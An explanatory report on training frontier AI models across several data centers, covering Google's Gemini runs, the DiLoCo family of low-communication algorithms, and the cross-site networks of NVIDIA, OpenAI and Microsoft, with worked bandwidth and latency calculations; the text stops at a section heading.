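# Training frontier AI models across several data centers, and the part played by DiLoCo

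## Late 2023: Gemini Ultra is trained across data centers, and DiLoCo is published

Multi-site training means training one AI model on chips in more than one data center. Developers are interested in it because a single site can run out of electricity or floor space before it holds enough chips. At the end of 2023, Google published two accounts of multi-site training, a month apart, describing different methods.

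In November, *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) described an algorithm that lets distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging data only once in several hundred steps. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the researchers, all at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tested it on small models. On 6 December Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the Gemini 1.0 models in *Introducing Gemini* (2023). The accompanying technical report, *Gemini* (2023), disclosed that Google had trained the largest of them, Gemini Ultra, across several data centers. Google's network was fast enough for the usual training method to work between sites, whereas DiLoCo changes the method so that a much slower network will do.

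### How training works, and what distance does to it

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the text, and compute a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would increase the error. An optimizer then moves each parameter slightly in the opposite direction. A large training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

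No single chip could finish such a run in a useful time, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different parts of the batch. Their gradients differ because each copy processes different text, so the copies average the gradients, in an operation called an all-reduce, before updating their weights. Every copy then makes the same update, so they stay identical. This training is called synchronous because each copy waits for the others at every step.

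Model parallelism splits the model itself, so that each chip holds only a part. Large models need it because they don't fit on one chip. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter in Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives a limit of about 9 billion parameters for one TPU v5p (a Google AI chip with 96 GB of memory) when the chip also stores what the optimizer needs. The usual form of model parallelism requires chips to swap intermediate results inside every layer, and computation stops until those results arrive. Data parallelism causes less waiting, because a layer's gradients can travel while the chips are still computing the gradients of other layers. Engineers therefore tend to split the model inside a pod, a large block of TPUs with its own fast network, and to use plain data parallelism between pods.

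Distance then enters in two ways. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, write the time for one message as

$$T = \frac{M}{B} + \frac{D}{v}$$

where M is the size of the message, B the bandwidth of the link, D the distance and v the speed of the signal, about 200,000 km per second in ordinary fiber. The first term is the cost of limited bandwidth and the second is latency. A thousand kilometers of fiber adds 5 milliseconds each way. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI points to a further delay in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the news site Transformer: loading and unloading data takes a fixed time at each connection, and a longer route has more connections.

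An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for exchanging a frontier model's gradients. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a business connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) with 100 milliseconds of latency could carry the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in a second, but frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. The delay also recurs at every training step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run in the style of Meta's Llama models, with a step about every 6 seconds, and estimates that training would take roughly ten times as long if each exchange took 60 seconds.

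Researchers disagree about whether latency or bandwidth matters more. In a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean argued that a 50-millisecond delay makes little difference because each training step of a large model takes at least a few seconds. His colleague Noam Shazeer added that only bandwidth matters. In simulations for *CrossPipe* (2025) with a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, latencies from 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect on running time, while bandwidth had a large effect.

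Papavasileiou and colleagues, of the fiber manufacturer Corning, concluded the opposite. They simulated training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs in two data centers. With Nvidia's H100 chips, training took about 26 times as long with the data centers 1,000 km apart as with them 0.3 km apart. In a smaller version of the simulation, doubling the bandwidth barely helped.

The most likely reason for the gap is the number of exchanges. The Corning simulation synchronizes gradients layer by layer, so the delay recurs many times within a step. The paper leaves bundling gradients into larger messages to future work. Dean's arithmetic holds when the delay occurs only once or a few times per step. Bundling can reduce the number of exchanges, but the total volume of gradients grows with the model, so the bandwidth requirement is harder to reduce than the delay.

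### What Google disclosed about Gemini Ultra

Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUv4 chips, which it installs in SuperPods of 4,096. Optical switches can rearrange blocks of 64 chips within a SuperPod in about ten seconds, and Google kept a few blocks in each SuperPod as spares and for maintenance. Ultra needed more than one SuperPod. According to *Gemini*, Google connected SuperPods in multiple data centers over its own networks, split the model among the chips within each SuperPod, and used data parallelism across SuperPods. Google called the latencies and bandwidths of its network "sufficient to support the commonly used synchronous training paradigm." A single program directed the whole run, and Google's compiler scheduled communication in advance to overlap with computation as much as possible.

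Hardware failures are especially disruptive in synchronous training because one broken machine can hold up every copy of the model. Google kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory and restarted from an intact one after a failure, whereas earlier runs had reloaded a saved version from storage. It credited this with raising goodput, the share of a job's elapsed time spent computing useful new steps, from 85% to 97% on its largest job. This figure is weak evidence of how much the distance between data centers slows training, because time spent on a step still counts as useful when the network slows that step down.

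In its account of the infrastructure, Google did not give the number of data centers, the distances between them or the link speeds, so "multiple datacenters" could mean neighboring buildings. The week after the launch, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD, a trade publication on data centers, that Ultra "was trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites," but he would not say how many. He said Google used this arrangement because a run can withstand power trouble at one location, and because Google can assemble a larger cluster than the space and power of one location would allow.

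Google has confirmed that it trained a frontier model synchronously across more than one site in 2023. It did not disclose how far apart the sites were, though it gave somewhat more information about where it trained later Gemini models.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard and colleagues started from the case where no such network exists. They adapted federated averaging, a 2017 method for training a shared model on many phones while keeping each phone's data private. DiLoCo replaces each phone with a learner (called a "worker" in the 2023 paper), which is a group of chips in one location with its own copy of the model and its own portion of the training data. The chips within a learner can still use ordinary data and model parallelism.

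Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t, each of the k learners receives the same shared weights, θ<sup>(t−1)</sup>. Each then takes H inner steps with AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, and during that time the learners exchange nothing. Learner i finishes with new weights θ<sub>i</sub><sup>(t)</sup>. Its outer gradient is its old weights minus its new ones, and DiLoCo averages these across learners:

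$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

The order of subtraction may look backwards. Optimizers subtract gradients, however, so subtracting this one moves the shared weights toward the places where the learners ended up. A second optimizer makes that outer step:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

For the outer optimizer Douillard and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum, which adds to each update a decaying memory v of earlier ones. In its common form the outer step is

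$$v^{(t)} = \mu v^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu v^{(t)}\right)$$

with a learning rate η of 0.7 and a momentum μ of 0.9 in their experiments. The learners then receive the new shared weights and begin the next round.

Suppose that one weight starts at 1.00 and that two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.92. In the first round, Nesterov momentum instead subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106, which sets the weight to about 0.894, slightly below both learners' values. Douillard and colleagues found that plainer outer optimizers, including one equivalent to federated averaging, did worse. They hypothesize that Nesterov's correction suits outer gradients that span hundreds of steps.

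AdamW also maintains running statistics for every parameter, and each learner keeps its own from round to round. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) calls this an important difference from the federated method closest to DiLoCo. Douillard and colleagues tried sharing the statistics too, but this tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement.

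This version of DiLoCo is synchronous. Learners work alone for H steps, but all of them must finish before the outer step, so a slow learner delays the rest. The DiLoCo paper lists this among the method's limitations.

### The 2023 experiment

In the main experiment, the team used eight learners to train a 150-million-parameter model on C4, a public dataset of web text. They first trained the model conventionally for 24,000 steps, then ran 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. To make the test harder, they sorted the text into clusters so that each learner trained on a different kind. They evaluated the model by its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

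| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Exchange between learners | Time, in steps | Compute and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | Every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| One learner, 8 times as many steps | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |
| DiLoCo, eight learners | Every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |

The most important comparison is between DiLoCo and data parallelism with the larger batch, since both used the same compute and number of steps. DiLoCo reached a slightly better perplexity with 500 times less communication. It did not beat a single learner that took eight times as many steps. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that DiLoCo therefore gets less out of its compute and data than a longer sequential run would.

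In the DiLoCo experiments, exchanging outer gradients every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Randomly discarding half of the outer gradients, to imitate a network that often fails, raised it by 2.1% in the clustered setting. Starting from an untrained model raised perplexity by about 0.1 points. Using more than eight learners helped little, with perplexity at 14.91 for 16 learners and 14.96 for 64.

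Two features of the experiment limit what it can prove about real sites. The time column counts training steps, which the authors treated as a good stand-in for hours because communication was rare. Their machines, each with 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs, were "not necessarily co-located in the same geographic region," but the results measure how well the model learned, not how fast it trained over a slow long-distance link.

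The other limit is model size. The team also trained models of 60 million and 400 million parameters, and DiLoCo improved their perplexity by 4.33% and 7.49%. The baseline was a single learner with an eighth of the compute, so these results don't show how DiLoCo compares with synchronous data parallelism at those sizes. The team noted that leading models of the time were about a thousand times larger. They expected that DiLoCo might work even better at scale, and wrote that this would have to be tested.

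### What the saving means for a large model

If a model has 100 billion parameters and the sites send each value in 2 bytes, one exchange comes to 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, ignoring the overhead of the all-reduce. If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange gradients at every step, the link must carry 160 Gbps, even if the transfer overlaps perfectly with computation. DiLoCo with H = 500 sends the same 1,600 gigabits once every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, for an average of 0.32 Gbps. Each exchange still requires as much communication as before, as *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) makes clear. DiLoCo lowers the average only by making exchanges less frequent.

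The average data rate understates the link speed a developer would need, because the data is still sent in one burst. In the original algorithm, every learner stops computing until the exchange is over, a drawback that *Cross-region Model Training with Communication-Computation Overlapping and Delay Compensation* (2025) also points out. On a 5 Gbps link, the burst halts training for 320 seconds, about 6% of the total time. On a 0.32 Gbps link, which matches the average, the exchange would take 5,000 seconds and the whole run would take twice as long. Cutting the pause to 10 seconds would again require 160 Gbps.

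Even so, DiLoCo loses only a little time over the 5 Gbps link, whereas synchronous training would spend 320 seconds communicating for every 10 seconds of computing. Latency makes little difference in either case, because a few milliseconds of travel time is negligible next to a transfer of more than five minutes.

Douillard and colleagues tried discarding part of each outer gradient before sending it, because the burst could saturate a network. Dropping half the values raised perplexity by 0.39%. In the example above, that would cut the pause to more than 160 seconds, with the exact length depending on how compactly the learners could mark which values they had kept. To reduce the pause further, later versions of DiLoCo sent the model in pieces and let the learners compute during the transfer.

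## From 2024: the plans reported and the multi-site runs confirmed

A developer can also shorten the pause by building a faster link, and by 2024 the largest companies were preparing to do so. That September, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) reported in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to spread large training runs over several campuses. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers. Their figures are outside estimates, drawn partly from the firm's own database of more than 5,000 data centers, and many were forecasts.

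### Google's neighboring campuses

SemiAnalysis identified two regions where Google had built large data centers close together, one in Iowa and Nebraska and the other around Columbus, Ohio. In the first, sites in Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles away. Council Bluffs and Papillion together had more than 500 megawatts of capacity in 2023, much of it for TPUs. SemiAnalysis expected the four sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026, and three campuses around Columbus to reach 1 gigawatt by the end of 2025. It thought Google could also connect the two regions and train a single model on several gigawatts.

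Within either region, latency is tiny. Fifty miles of fiber adds about 0.4 milliseconds each way.

According to Patel and colleagues, Google used software called MegaScaler to divide its runs among sites. MegaScaler works with Pathways, the system that lets one program control all the chips in a run. It could spread training over several pods in a campus and several campuses in a region, with every copy of the model exchanging data with every other copy. Google had designed Pathways with asynchronous work in mind, but SemiAnalysis described all its production uses as fully synchronous. Patel and colleagues considered this a possible weakness, because Google might have to rewrite much of MegaScaler or start again if the industry moved to asynchronous training.

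### The plan attributed to OpenAI and Microsoft

SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI and Microsoft intended to connect several very large campuses and run training across the whole United States. It predicted that they would be the first to have a computing system of several gigawatts, and that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would eventually be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined.

SemiAnalysis sells the detailed account of this plan to subscribers. The free part doesn't list the sites to be connected, and it gives only the firm's expectations about the training method. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, as saying that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. From this and other actions, he inferred that the two companies had worked out how to train across sites. The contracts are good evidence that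 Microsoft wanted fast links, but weaker evidence about training, because a cloud company has many uses for fiber.

### The forecast of less frequent synchronization

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also wrote that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all used synchronous training, but they believed that a shift back to asynchronous methods was under way. Part of their argument was that when all chips work in lockstep, one chip that runs 10% slow delays the whole run by 10%. They cited a run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which more and more chips became slightly slow. The share of the chips' peak computing capacity in use fell from 40% to 30% before engineers removed the slow ones.

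For the near term, the firm expected hierarchical synchronization, in which buildings on one campus exchange updates often, campuses in the same region less often, and distant regions least often. If buildings combined their gradients at every step, campuses merged their results every 10 steps, and regions every 100, the links between regions would carry a hundredth of the traffic that step-by-step training requires. However, the regions' copies of the model would diverge between merges, because each copy learns from different text.

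The campuses do not have to be the same size. In SemiAnalysis's example, campus A has 100,000 GPUs and campus B has 75,000, so B processes a batch about three-quarters as large and its result gets less weight in the merge. If A's data would change a parameter by 0.10 and B's by 0.03, the merged change is

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 0.10 + 75{,}000 \times 0.03}{175{,}000} = 0.07$$

A plain average would give 0.065, which counts each piece of B's text more heavily than each piece of A's.

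Hierarchical synchronization still makes the groups wait for one another at every merge, while asynchronous training removes the wait. Patel and colleagues used DistBelief, a Google system from 2012, as their example. Each copy of a model in DistBelief sends its updates to central machines called parameter servers and continues training without waiting for the other copies. By the time an update arrives, other copies may already have changed the weights it was meant for. Developers abandoned the approach when newer kinds of model failed to train reliably with it.

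Patel and colleagues predicted that OpenAI would overcome this with better optimizers. They offered no experimental evidence, and they acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to merge separately trained copies of models as large as GPT-3 or GPT-4.

The free part of the report does not mention DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind had published ten months earlier. DiLoCo resembles hierarchical synchronization, but it adds an outer optimizer to the simple weighted average that SemiAnalysis described.

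### Would latency or bandwidth be the limit?

SemiAnalysis expected the linked campuses to train models with 100 trillion parameters or more. At 4 bytes per parameter, one exchange comes to 400 terabytes, or 3.2 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The firm assumed that links could soon carry about 5 petabits per second between campuses in one region, and 1 petabit per second between regions. The transfer times are then

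$$\frac{3.2}{5} = 0.64 \text{ seconds within a region}, \qquad \frac{3.2}{1} = 3.2 \text{ seconds between regions}$$

Patel and colleagues gave the 0.64-second figure, which is correct, and concluded that exchanges between campuses would not be a major bottleneck. Under the same assumptions, an exchange between regions would take five times as long.

They nevertheless expected latency to be the limit in the long term. They estimated that a round trip between the US coasts would take 43.2 milliseconds, excluding equipment delays, which is little more than 1% of the 3.2 seconds needed to send the data. For the transfer to take only as long as the round trip, the regions would need a link of about 74 petabits per second.

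The firm reasons that permits and trenches account for most of the expense of a fiber route, so laying 1,000 pairs of fibers between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200. A company can therefore buy more bandwidth, but it cannot make the signal travel faster. It is fair to say that signal delay will remain once companies have bought all the bandwidth they want. But on the firm's own numbers, bandwidth would be the larger problem for a long time, unless a run had to make many separate exchanges in each step.

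Epoch AI found a similar balance for a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, trained at 23 sites along a 4,800 km network. With links of 6 petabits per second, each synchronization would take about 220 milliseconds, including only 24 for the signal to travel. A training step would last about 5 seconds, so synchronizing at every step would lengthen the run by 5% at most. If a company could build such links, distance alone would not rule out synchronous training.

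### Google kept its training synchronous

Google's later statements agree with SemiAnalysis's description of Google's methods. In the February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jeff Dean said that Google's largest runs used many pods in multiple metropolitan areas, and that Google could do this "fully synchronously." Those sites must be farther apart than neighboring buildings, but not necessarily by much, since nearby cities such as Omaha and Lincoln are in separate metropolitan areas.

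Dean thought that growing scale might push Google toward somewhat more asynchrony. He said its researchers had been happy to avoid it because synchronous training is easier to reason about. Noam Shazeer remembered the asynchronous years less fondly, because an experiment's outcome could depend on what other programs the machines were running.

Google then confirmed the method for a particular family of models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a completed training run that used synchronous data parallelism over multiple pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips, distributed across multiple data centers.

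The team also described how it handled hardware failures, which interrupted the synchronous run several times an hour. Previously, such a failure could stop training for ten minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. For Gemini 2.5, the system dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, and training then ran at about 97% of its normal rate until the group recovered. SemiAnalysis had argued that a single failed GPU could force 100,000 others to restart. Google's system avoided much of the time lost to such restarts while keeping training synchronous.

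Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports this as a goodput of 93%, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0 at a smaller scale. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks that engineers needed for debugging, so the chips spent about 89% of the time making useful progress.

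As with Gemini Ultra, the figure does not show how much time was lost because of the distance between data centers. The Gemini Team attributed the lost 6.6% to rearranging the chips after failures and to rare cases in which rearranging them did not work.

Epoch AI describes the data centers used for Gemini 2.5 as nearby buildings. The Gemini Team's account of the infrastructure doesn't give the number of sites or the distances between them.

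In April 2026 Google announced a new network, called Virgo, that could connect far more chips. According to *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026), Virgo can join 134,000 of Google's eighth-generation training chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster. Pathways would direct the work. The announcement doesn't name any model that Google had trained on such a cluster.

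### NVIDIA's demonstration over 1,000 km

NVIDIA published the distance and signal delay for its own two-site run. To demonstrate new features of its NeMo training software, it trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The round-trip signal delay was 21 milliseconds. Training across both sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and the share of the GPUs' peak computing capacity in use fell from 51% to 49%.

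NVIDIA used synchronous data parallelism between the cities, with a technique called hierarchical all-reduce. This changes the route that gradients take, while all the copies of the model stay identical. Despite the similar name, it is not the hierarchical synchronization that SemiAnalysis expected.

Suppose that each city has four chips, and that each chip has computed a full set of gradients. The procedure has three stages:

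1. Within each city, the chips divide the gradients into quarters, and each chip adds up one quarter for the whole site.
2. Each chip exchanges its quarter with its counterpart in the other city, and the two add their results.
3. Within each city, the chips share the finished quarters, so that every chip has the complete sum.

Only one set of gradients, instead of four, has to cross the long link in each direction. NVIDIA also split the transfer into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing, which hid much of the delay.

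NVIDIA's result, a loss of less than 4%, conflicts with the simulation by Corning's researchers, in which training slowed drastically over the same distance. The models and the numbers of GPUs differ, but a measurement on real machines deserves more weight than a simulation. NVIDIA's measurement suggests that good software can hide most of the latency.

NVIDIA's test demonstrated speed, but the company did not report how long the two-site run lasted, how well the resulting model performed or how much bandwidth the link had. It also sells the hardware and had a product to promote. The test used 1,536 GPUs at each site, far fewer than a frontier run. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading training clusters had already reached 100,000 GPUs in 2024.

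### GPT-4.5 and "multicluster" training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and, in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), called it its largest model for chat so far. In an April video about the training run, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough computing power for the model: "We had to go to multicluster training." The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood transcribed his remarks in *GPT 4.5*.

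This confirms that a completed OpenAI run used more than one cluster, but not that the clusters were in different places. One site can contain several clusters, as Google's sites did for Gemini Ultra. In the passages Lockwood transcribed, Tootoonchian did not give locations or distances or explain how the clusters combined their work.

A further hint comes from *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper that Lockwood quotes in separate notes on multicluster training and attributes to OpenAI. According to the passage he quotes, the machines in a large synchronous job can fill most of a data center "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid." The passage concerns large training jobs in general and does not mention GPT-4.5. An electricity grid can cover a very large area, so the phrase sets only a loose limit on how far apart the data centers could be.

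A participant in the video also used the term "semi-synchronous", but about future training runs, not GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the discussion, the question was whether anyone would ever carry out a synchronous pretraining run on 10 million GPUs or more. One participant, whom the notes do not identify, replied, "I would call it semi-synchronous." In Lockwood's transcript, a participant similarly expects 10 million GPUs to work on one AI system without every part communicating with every other part.

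These remarks support SemiAnalysis's view that people at OpenAI expected to loosen synchronization eventually. But Tootoonchian's priority for the next tenfold increase in scale was fault tolerance. He said GPT-4.5 had been at the edge of what OpenAI's existing systems could keep running.

### Microsoft connects Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft has confirmed that it built the kind of network SemiAnalysis described. At its 2025 Build conference, Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said the company's AI wide-area network (AI WAN) supported up to 400 terabits per second. Lockwood quotes him as saying this allowed large training runs across multiple regions of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

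At that speed, one exchange would take 8 seconds for SemiAnalysis's 100-trillion-parameter model and 0.08 seconds for a 1-trillion-parameter model. Both times are best cases, because Guthrie was describing the network's maximum bandwidth, not the capacity between two particular sites.

In November 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* announced that the network connected a new data center near Atlanta with one in Wisconsin. Both use a design called Fairwater, and each can hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. GeekWire puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, slightly farther than in NVIDIA's demonstration. Microsoft had added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year.

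Microsoft wants to use the connection to run one training job across sites in different states, according to its companion article, *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. All the GPUs would update the model at the same time, which amounts to synchronous data parallelism. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said that developers needed to train across multiple regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet," because no one else had reached Microsoft's scale.

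His remark seems to conflict with Dean's statement, nine months earlier, that Google was already training across metropolitan areas. The two men may have had different distances in mind, since a cloud region can include data centers in several cities, while Wisconsin and Atlanta are five states apart.

Neither Microsoft article names a model trained across the two sites. Microsoft says it can also use the connection to assign fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production to whichever machines are free, and these separate jobs need far less coordination than a single pretraining run. In November 2025, Microsoft therefore confirmed a working link and its intention to train over it.

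In May 2026, OpenAI, which uses the Fairwater machines, described its pretraining as synchronous in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*. It had developed a network protocol called MRC to keep such jobs running when connections fail. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using a path within microseconds of a problem. While training a recent frontier model, OpenAI restarted four major network switches without having to coordinate with the team running the job.

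By then, OpenAI had installed MRC at Fairwater and at its site in Abilene, Texas, and had trained multiple models with it. Twenty months after SemiAnalysis predicted a return to asynchronous training, OpenAI was still working to make synchronous training more reliable. Its account of MRC does not mention a run that spanned two sites.

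## From 2024: DiLoCo grows from small experiments to a run across four regions

While the largest companies were building faster links, other researchers were trying to train models over slow ones. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues had tested DiLoCo on models of up to 400 million parameters, but had not timed it over slow connections between distant sites. In 2024, researchers began to test it on larger models and to time it over such connections.

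### Prime Intellect's larger models

Prime Intellect, a startup that develops open-source AI, ran the first outside test of DiLoCo. Its OpenDiLoCo project repeated the main 2023 experiment with eight learners and a 150-million-parameter model. DiLoCo again reached a lower perplexity than conventional training that used the same compute and a batch eight times larger, while communicating 500 times less. Prime Intellect then used the method on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. It also found that learners could average their outer gradients as 16-bit numbers without losing quality, which halves the traffic compared with 32-bit numbers.

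Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-1, on machines across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute computing power, and early partners included the AI company Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis. The training method was DiLoCo, according to the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release*.

INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo could sustain a fairly large training run across continents. Measuring how much the method reduces model quality requires a matched pair of runs, one conventional and one with DiLoCo.

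### The 2025 scaling-law study

Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google ran many such pairs for *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* to find scaling laws, which are formulas that are fitted to small training runs and predict the results of larger ones. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each. Then they used the formulas to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

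Both methods processed the same amount of text at each size. In the DiLoCo runs, the learners split each batch, so adding learners did not add compute. The table gives the difference in loss, a measure of prediction error, between DiLoCo and conventional data parallelism. A negative number means DiLoCo did better.

| Model size | One learner | Two learners | Four learners | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
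| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Adding learners lowers a model's quality, but less so in larger models. The formulas predicted that DiLoCo with two learners would beat conventional training above several billion parameters, and it did at 4 billion and 10 billion.

The column for one learner shows DiLoCo without any exchange between learners. Its advantage there comes from the outer optimizer, which still applies momentum every 30 steps. Some of DiLoCo's good showing is therefore due to a better optimizer, which a developer with a single site could also use. Measured against one learner, the loss with eight learners at 2.4 billion parameters is 1.5% higher, not 1.1%.

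A percentage of loss is hard to interpret, so Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* converts it into compute. Going from one learner to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, 10,000 learners would need about six times as much compute:

$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 1.5^{4.4} \approx 6$$

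That extrapolation matters for projects that want to use thousands of volunteers' machines. A company joining a handful of data centers would be closer to the first figure, and the penalty may be lower still for large models. Charles and colleagues' 2.4-billion-parameter model used 3.4 times as much compute as their 1.3-billion-parameter model, and with conventional training the loss fell from 2.460 to 2.326. DiLoCo with eight learners reached 2.351 at the larger size. By a rough interpolation, DiLoCo would need about 1.26 times the compute to match conventional training.

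However, these runs exchanged outer gradients every 30 steps, compared with every 500 in the 2023 experiment. The table does not show how much very rare exchanges would worsen the results at the same sizes.

### Streaming DiLoCo removes the burst

Exchanges were infrequent, but each still sent its data in a burst. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, a burst halted training for 320 seconds at 5 Gbps.

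Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one after another. Learners continue training while a fragment is in transit. They also round the values they send, sometimes to 4 bits each.

Suppose the learners in the example divide the model into 25 fragments of 64 gigabits. They still send each fragment once every 500 steps, so they send one every 20 steps. If the merged fragment can arrive two steps late, the link has 20 seconds to carry it and needs 3.2 Gbps. Rounding each value from 16 bits to 4 would reduce this to 0.8 Gbps. Training continues during the transfer, whereas the original algorithm paused it and needed 160 Gbps to keep each pause to 10 seconds.

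The drawback is that each learner has taken more training steps by the time the merged fragment arrives. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports that a delay of a few steps makes little difference to quality. A variant called eager updates allows a longer delay, so that an exchange can overlap with an entire round of inner steps. Its quality was competitive with standard DiLoCo's when the links were slow.

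### Decoupled DiLoCo lets learners run at their own pace

Streaming DiLoCo hid the communication but still required all learners to advance together, so one slow or broken learner could hold up the rest. In April 2026, a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research, led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles, removed this requirement in Decoupled DiLoCo.

The new version has a central program, the syncer, which holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. In the team's experiments, the model had 24 fragments and each fragment was due for an exchange every 24 steps, so one was due at every step. An exchange works as follows:

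1. Each learner trains on its own text without waiting for the others. After every step it sends the syncer a count of the steps and tokens (pieces of text) it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report. This is the quorum, and in most of the experiments it was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that slower learners can take part. This is the grace window.
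4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges their changes and takes the outer step.
5. It sends the new fragment to the learners, and each learner overwrites its own version. Any changes the learner made to that fragment in the meantime are lost.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. If learners can accept a fragment τ steps late, the spare time is

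$$\text{slack} = \tau \times \text{step time} - (\text{time to reach quorum} + \text{time to synchronize})$$

If τ = 2, a step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 1 second and synchronizing takes 4 seconds, the slack is 5 seconds. The syncer can wait for most of that time without delaying training.

Learners that work at different speeds will have processed different amounts of text, so the syncer gives each one a weight:

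$$\text{weight} = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

The team's formula multiplies the number of tokens a learner has processed by its average number of tokens per step, both in millions. A learner that has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. A slower one that has completed 18 steps of the same size gets 18 × 1 = 18. A learner that has lost half its chips, and has processed 12 million tokens in 24 steps, gets 12 × 0.5 = 6, whereas weighting by tokens alone would give it 12. The formula gives smaller batches less weight because a step computed from less text is less reliable.

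The Decoupled DiLoCo team also found a problem with merging: different learners' outer gradients point in almost unrelated directions, so their plain average is much shorter than any one of them, only about a quarter as long with 16 learners. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, then combines them. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, using this method for everything except the word-embedding table raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

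The syncer resembles the parameter servers of DistBelief, Google's asynchronous system from 2012, but it avoids outdated gradients because every gradient updates the local weights it was computed from. The syncer merges the accumulated changes later.

If a learner stalls briefly, it resumes from its slightly outdated weights. After a long failure, it copies the model and the optimizer's statistics from a healthy learner while the other learners continue training.

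### Measured quality and simulated goodput

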